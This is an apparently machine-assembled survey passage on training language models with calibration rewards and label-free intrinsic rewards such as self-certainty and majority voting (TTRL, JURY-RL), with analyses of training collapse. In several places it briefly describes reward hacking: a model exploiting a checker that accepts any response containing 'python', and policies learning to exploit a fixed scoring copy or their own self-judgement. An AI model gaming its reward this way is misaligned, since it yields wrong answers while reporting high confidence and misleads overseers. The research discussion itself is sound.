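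After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The training improved the model's average calibration but did not teach it to recognize hard problems.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence stated in each response with a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own correctness score. They then select an equal number of responses for each target value. The model learns to state its confidence from all the selected responses, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

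Starting RLCR from this model lowered the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other tasks. Accuracy rose by almost 2 points on both. The imitation stage in Damani and colleagues' experiment had lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, possibly because it taught the model to imitate another model's analysis, whereas CalibSFT keeps the model's own text and changes only the confidence number.

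Fan and colleagues trace part of the problem to having the model write its confidence as text. If a model writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half, its average squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 0.7. Training therefore favours a single number in each situation. This does not explain why different questions receive the same number, but in their experiments, models trained with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO all ended up effectively using fewer than ten confidence values.

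Their alternative, CREDO, reads the confidence from the model's probabilities for two reserved tokens, H and L:

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

If H has a probability of 0.6 and L has 0.2, the confidence c is 0.75. Since c varies smoothly with the model's parameters, training can adjust it directly, without sampling a number and rewarding it. CREDO also gives more weight to responses with surprising results, such as confident mistakes. In one mathematics run, removing this weighting lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 72.1%, so a good confidence estimate can help a model learn to answer correctly.

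More finely graded confidence scores are useful to someone who wants to act only on reliable answers. On mathematics, CREDO offered 372 different confidence thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR and 22 for DCPO. Among the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence, CREDO's were correct 98.6% of the time, compared with 95.8% for DCPO, 95.2% for RLCR and 92.7% for GRPO.

### Confidence in the verdict

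All these methods take z from the verifier, so they train the model to predict whether the verifier will accept an answer. If the verifier wrongly accepts a share ρ+ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share ρ− of right ones, the most rewarding confidence under RLCR is

q = p(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)ρ+

With ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.1, a model that is certainly right should state 0.9, and one that is certainly wrong should state 0.2. Tan and colleagues list this effect of verifier errors on confidence as a limitation of their work. Damani and colleagues found that verifier errors could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. Their HotpotQA training used exact string matching, so the model learned to predict whether its wording would match the answer key.

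Checker errors that a model can exploit are more serious. If a checker accepts every response containing "python", a model that always writes the word maximizes its reward by stating a confidence of 1, even when its answers are wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) computed from the same checker's verdicts would be 0.

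## Can a model's own confidence replace the verifier?

Calibration rewards train a model's confidence to match the verifier's verdicts. Intrinsic rewards replace those verdicts with the model's confidence or its agreement with itself, so training needs no ground truth. VeriFree and RLPR also reward a model's own probabilities, but only those it gives to a reference answer. Intrinsic rewards can bring large gains early in training and on small sets of problems, but on large sets, accuracy usually collapses eventually unless some outside check corrects the model's mistakes.

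### Certainty and agreement

One family of intrinsic rewards measures how certain the model is about each next token. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses self-certainty, which compares the model's distribution with a uniform distribution U that gives every token the same probability:

r(y) = (1/n) Σ KL(U‖π_t)

Here n is the number of tokens in the response and π_t is the model's distribution at position t. With a vocabulary of four tokens, self-certainty is 0 if each token has a probability of 0.25, 0.43 if one has 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and 2.08 if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The method, Intuitor, runs GRPO with this score in place of the verifier's. Related methods reward low entropy, which also favours distributions concentrated on a few tokens.

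The other family rewards agreement between responses. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, have the model answer each problem 64 times and treat the most common answer as the label:

r(y) = 1 if y gives the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the test problems themselves, without seeing their answers.

### How voting can work when most labels are wrong

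Early in a TTRL run on AIME 2024, the most common answer was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were the same as an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's wrong answers were scattered, so few of them matched a wrong label. Suppose the right answer is 113 and the model responds ten times:

| Answer | Votes | Reward from the vote | Reward from an answer key |
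|---|---|---|---|
| 204 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 113 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Seven other answers | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

The label, 204, is wrong, but seven of the ten rewards are right. In the real run, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's answers. If right answers are rare, a wrong label that matches 16.6% of the answers still gives about 83% correct rewards. The expected total is then 0.37 × 100% + 0.63 × 83%, or about 90%, close to the reported 92%.

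The effect reverses when the mistakes agree. If six responses say 204 and four say 113, the vote gets all ten rewards wrong.

The 92% figure also overstates how useful the rewards are for training, because most of the correct rewards are zeros for wrong answers. In the table, GRPO gives the two responses that answered 204 an advantage of +2.0 and every other response −0.5, including the correct one, so the update on this problem favours a wrong answer. Any improvement has to come from problems where the majority is right, or from learned behaviour that carries over between problems.

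### From 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024

TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. The trained model's single answers were more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote, because the labels improved along with the model. On MATH-500, TTRL did almost as well as training on the true answers to the same test problems.

However, Gupta and Joshi doubt every result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, because there is evidence that the model saw test questions during pre-training. Voting may simply help it retrieve memorized answers. Other models give some independent support. On AIME 2024, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 51.7% to 69.2% and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, but Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to 0%.

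Some of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Before TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, so something other than difficulty was lowering its score on the easiest ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After TTRL, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those problems was 71.2%. The model had probably learned to finish its answers and state them in the expected form.

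TTRL also needs a model that can already do the task to some extent. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 62.1% on one task, but only from 1.5% to 1.8% on another.

### Why intrinsic rewards sharpen existing preferences

He and colleagues argue that all intrinsic rewards make a model more likely to give the answers it already prefers. For majority voting, let p be the probability of the most common answer and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best policy for one round of rewards then has

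p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). A real update makes only part of this change. They prove that p approaches 1 over many updates if the most common answer stays the same and every update raises its probability.

Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40%, the right one at 35% and all others together at 25%, and each update doubles the odds of the most common answer. After three updates, the wrong answer has 84% and the right one 9%. If the right answer had started at 40%, it would have reached 84% instead. The update doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so this sharpening helps only when the model's most common answer is already right.

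Taking more votes does not help when the model prefers the wrong answer. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this problem from wrong labels caused by an unlucky sample. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 79% of the time with 15 votes and 98% of the time with 101. Their method makes smaller updates to the model when the vote is split. It matched or beat the best earlier label-free method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it still treats a confident wrong majority as reliable.

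He et al. observed the sharpening directly by training a small Qwen model on single problems, using low entropy as the reward. In 22 of 25 cases, the model became more certain of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. It changed a wrong answer to the right one in two cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in the remaining case.

### Rise and fall

In a larger experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with the true answers. At first, training with majority-vote rewards worked as well as training with the true answers on three competition tests, or slightly better. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. The researchers tried five intrinsic rewards and many training settings, and nearly all the runs eventually declined. Combining the most stable settings only delayed the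 collapse to about step 1,000.

The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Voting and self-certainty declined most slowly.

Self-certainty can still rise while accuracy falls, as *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) found for Intuitor. The score is averaged over tokens, so a response can score highly despite a few very uncertain steps. Scoring with a fixed copy of the model does not prevent exploitation either. Gupta and Joshi report that one policy learned to exploit such a copy by about training step 100.

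A model can lose the ability to solve some problems without its average accuracy falling. In a study of majority voting that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

### Why small datasets are safer

He and colleagues then varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, training each run for 600 updates. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same in all three repetitions. Measured by KL divergence, the policy moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. He and colleagues suggest that a model can overfit a few problems without changing its general behaviour.

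This may explain why TTRL works on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year. Training on the 40 problems of another competition, AMC 2023, also avoided collapse and improved accuracy on both AMC and AIME.

For the small runs, the researchers picked 32 problems for which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong. After step 100, none of the labels was right, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen. They think that sharpening carried over to other problems where the model's preference was correct. As with random rewards, a gain from TTRL therefore does not show that its labels were good.

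### Using collapse to choose a model

He et al. also use the collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary RLVR. They train the model with majority voting and record the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from training with true answers. The collapse step predicted this gain better than pass@k, and measuring it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs.

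Seven models and one benchmark are a small basis for such a rule. The researchers also say that the test needs no ground truth. Although the training uses no answer key, measuring the collapse step does require one, because they define a correct reward by comparison with the true answer.

### How problems collapse together

The sharpening argument treats each problem separately, so it cannot explain why adding problems makes training less stable. In October 2026, Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposed an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. Some parameters affect only one problem. Others shift the answers to all of them, such as a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. In the simplest version, each problem has two possible answers and the model's preference on problem i is

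z_i = u_i + λv

where z_i is the log-odds of one answer over the other, u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all problems, and λ is the strength of the shared part.

With N training problems, each u_i receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives a contribution from every problem. At first, the model favours different answers on different problems, so the contributions to v roughly cancel out. Chance then shifts v slightly in one direction. Where the model gives its preferred answer less than about 79% of the time, this small shift changes the next votes, which push v further in the same direction. Problems on which the model is already confident resist the shift.

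The outcome depends on whether the model settles on separate answers before the shared shift takes over. More problems slow the settling but not the shared shift, so the model collapses above a critical number of problems. This number is roughly proportional to 1/λ² and grows with the model's initial confidence.

In simulations with λ = 0.1, where the model initially gave its preferred answer 62% of the time, the critical number of problems was about 536. Accuracy stayed near its initial 80% with fewer problems but fell to 50% with more. In the latter case, the voting reward rose to almost 1 because the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem.

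Ding also trained a small neural network to decide which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. Collapse became more likely as the number of problems grew. When Ding forced the network to reverse its answer if the groups were swapped, it could no longer favor one answer overall, and no run collapsed. Adding a shared bias brought the collapse back. A bonus for an even split between the two answers stopped the network from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance because its answers came to follow another pattern unrelated to the sums.

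These experiments show that shared parameters can cause a collapse that depends on the number of problems. Ding did not test whether the same thing happens in a pretrained language model between 128 and 512 problems. Even for the small network, predictions made before training were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

### Proving the majority answer

Several methods keep the vote among the model's answers and add a small amount of outside verification. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the model answers each problem eight times. Lean checks only the most common answer, translated into a formal statement, and that answer is rewarded if the proof succeeds.

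If the majority answer cannot be proved, a substitute reward favours the more popular of the remaining answers. Suppose five responses say 12, two say 15 and one says 9. Without a proof of 12, each 12 receives −0.002, each 15 receives +0.108 and the 9 receives −0.204. Training continues without reinforcing the unproven majority answer, but it reinforces the runner-up, which nobody has checked either.

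They trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks, including programming and general knowledge:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Self-certainty | 29.75 | 28.39 | 40.95 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Majority vote with Lean check | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
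| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

On average, training with the Lean check matched training on the true answers. Qwen2.5-7B's averages were also equal, but it scored higher with true answers on the hardest mathematics test, AIME 2024 (18.3% vs. 13.8%), and higher with the Lean check on the general test MMLU-Pro (50.0% vs. 45.1%).

Another of their experiments suggests caution about small differences, such as the Lean check's 2.5-point lead over plain voting. They rewarded the majority answer even when its proof failed. By their formula, this is the same as plain voting, since the majority answer earns 1 either way. But Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.16 in this run and 41.42 with plain voting. Unless the set-ups differed in some other way, two runs can differ by 7 points by chance, perhaps because one collapses earlier.

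### Buying a few labels

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that wrong labels cause the collapse. Training stayed stable when they left out the problems whose majority answers were wrong. They then obtained true answers for 20% of the problems and used the majority answer as the label for many of the others.

Training still collapsed when the problems to label were chosen at random. It went best when the labeled problems were those where a true label would change GRPO's advantages most, measured as the distance between the advantages computed from the majority answer and those computed from the true label. If the majority is right, the distance is 0. If five of eight responses share a wrong answer and the other three are right, the true label reverses every advantage, and the distance is 5.7. If all eight are wrong, the true label only sets the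 advantages to zero, and the distance is 2.8.

Calculating this distance requires the true answer, so the practical version trains two small classifiers to predict the distance from the votes, the response lengths and the model's internal state. The method drops problems that have doubtful majorities and are not worth labeling. It consistently did better than TTRL in mathematics and logic, and its results came much closer to those of training with all the true answers but did not fully match them.

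### Weighted votes and self-checking

Even an inaccurate verifier can improve a vote. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Liao and colleagues (2026) in which a verifier that uses software tools gave some responses more weight in the vote. Only 25% to 39% of the responses it approved were correct, but training with the weighted votes beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

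A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose three responses give the wrong answer 12, two give the right answer 15, and five each give a different wrong answer. The verifier approves both 15s and four of the other five, so a third of its approvals are right. If approved responses count double, 15 gets four votes, 12 gets three and no other answer gets more than two. The wrong approvals do little harm because they are spread over different answers. In Liao and colleagues' study, removing all the rejected responses made results worse, possibly because the verifier had also rejected right ones.

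A model can sometimes verify its own answers, if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He et al. tested this on Countdown puzzles by having the model judge whether its own expression reached the target number. Rewards based on these judgements worked much better than rewarding low entropy. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit its own judgement, then recovered to somewhat above half. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two checking prompts, while the version trained to follow instructions learned with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.
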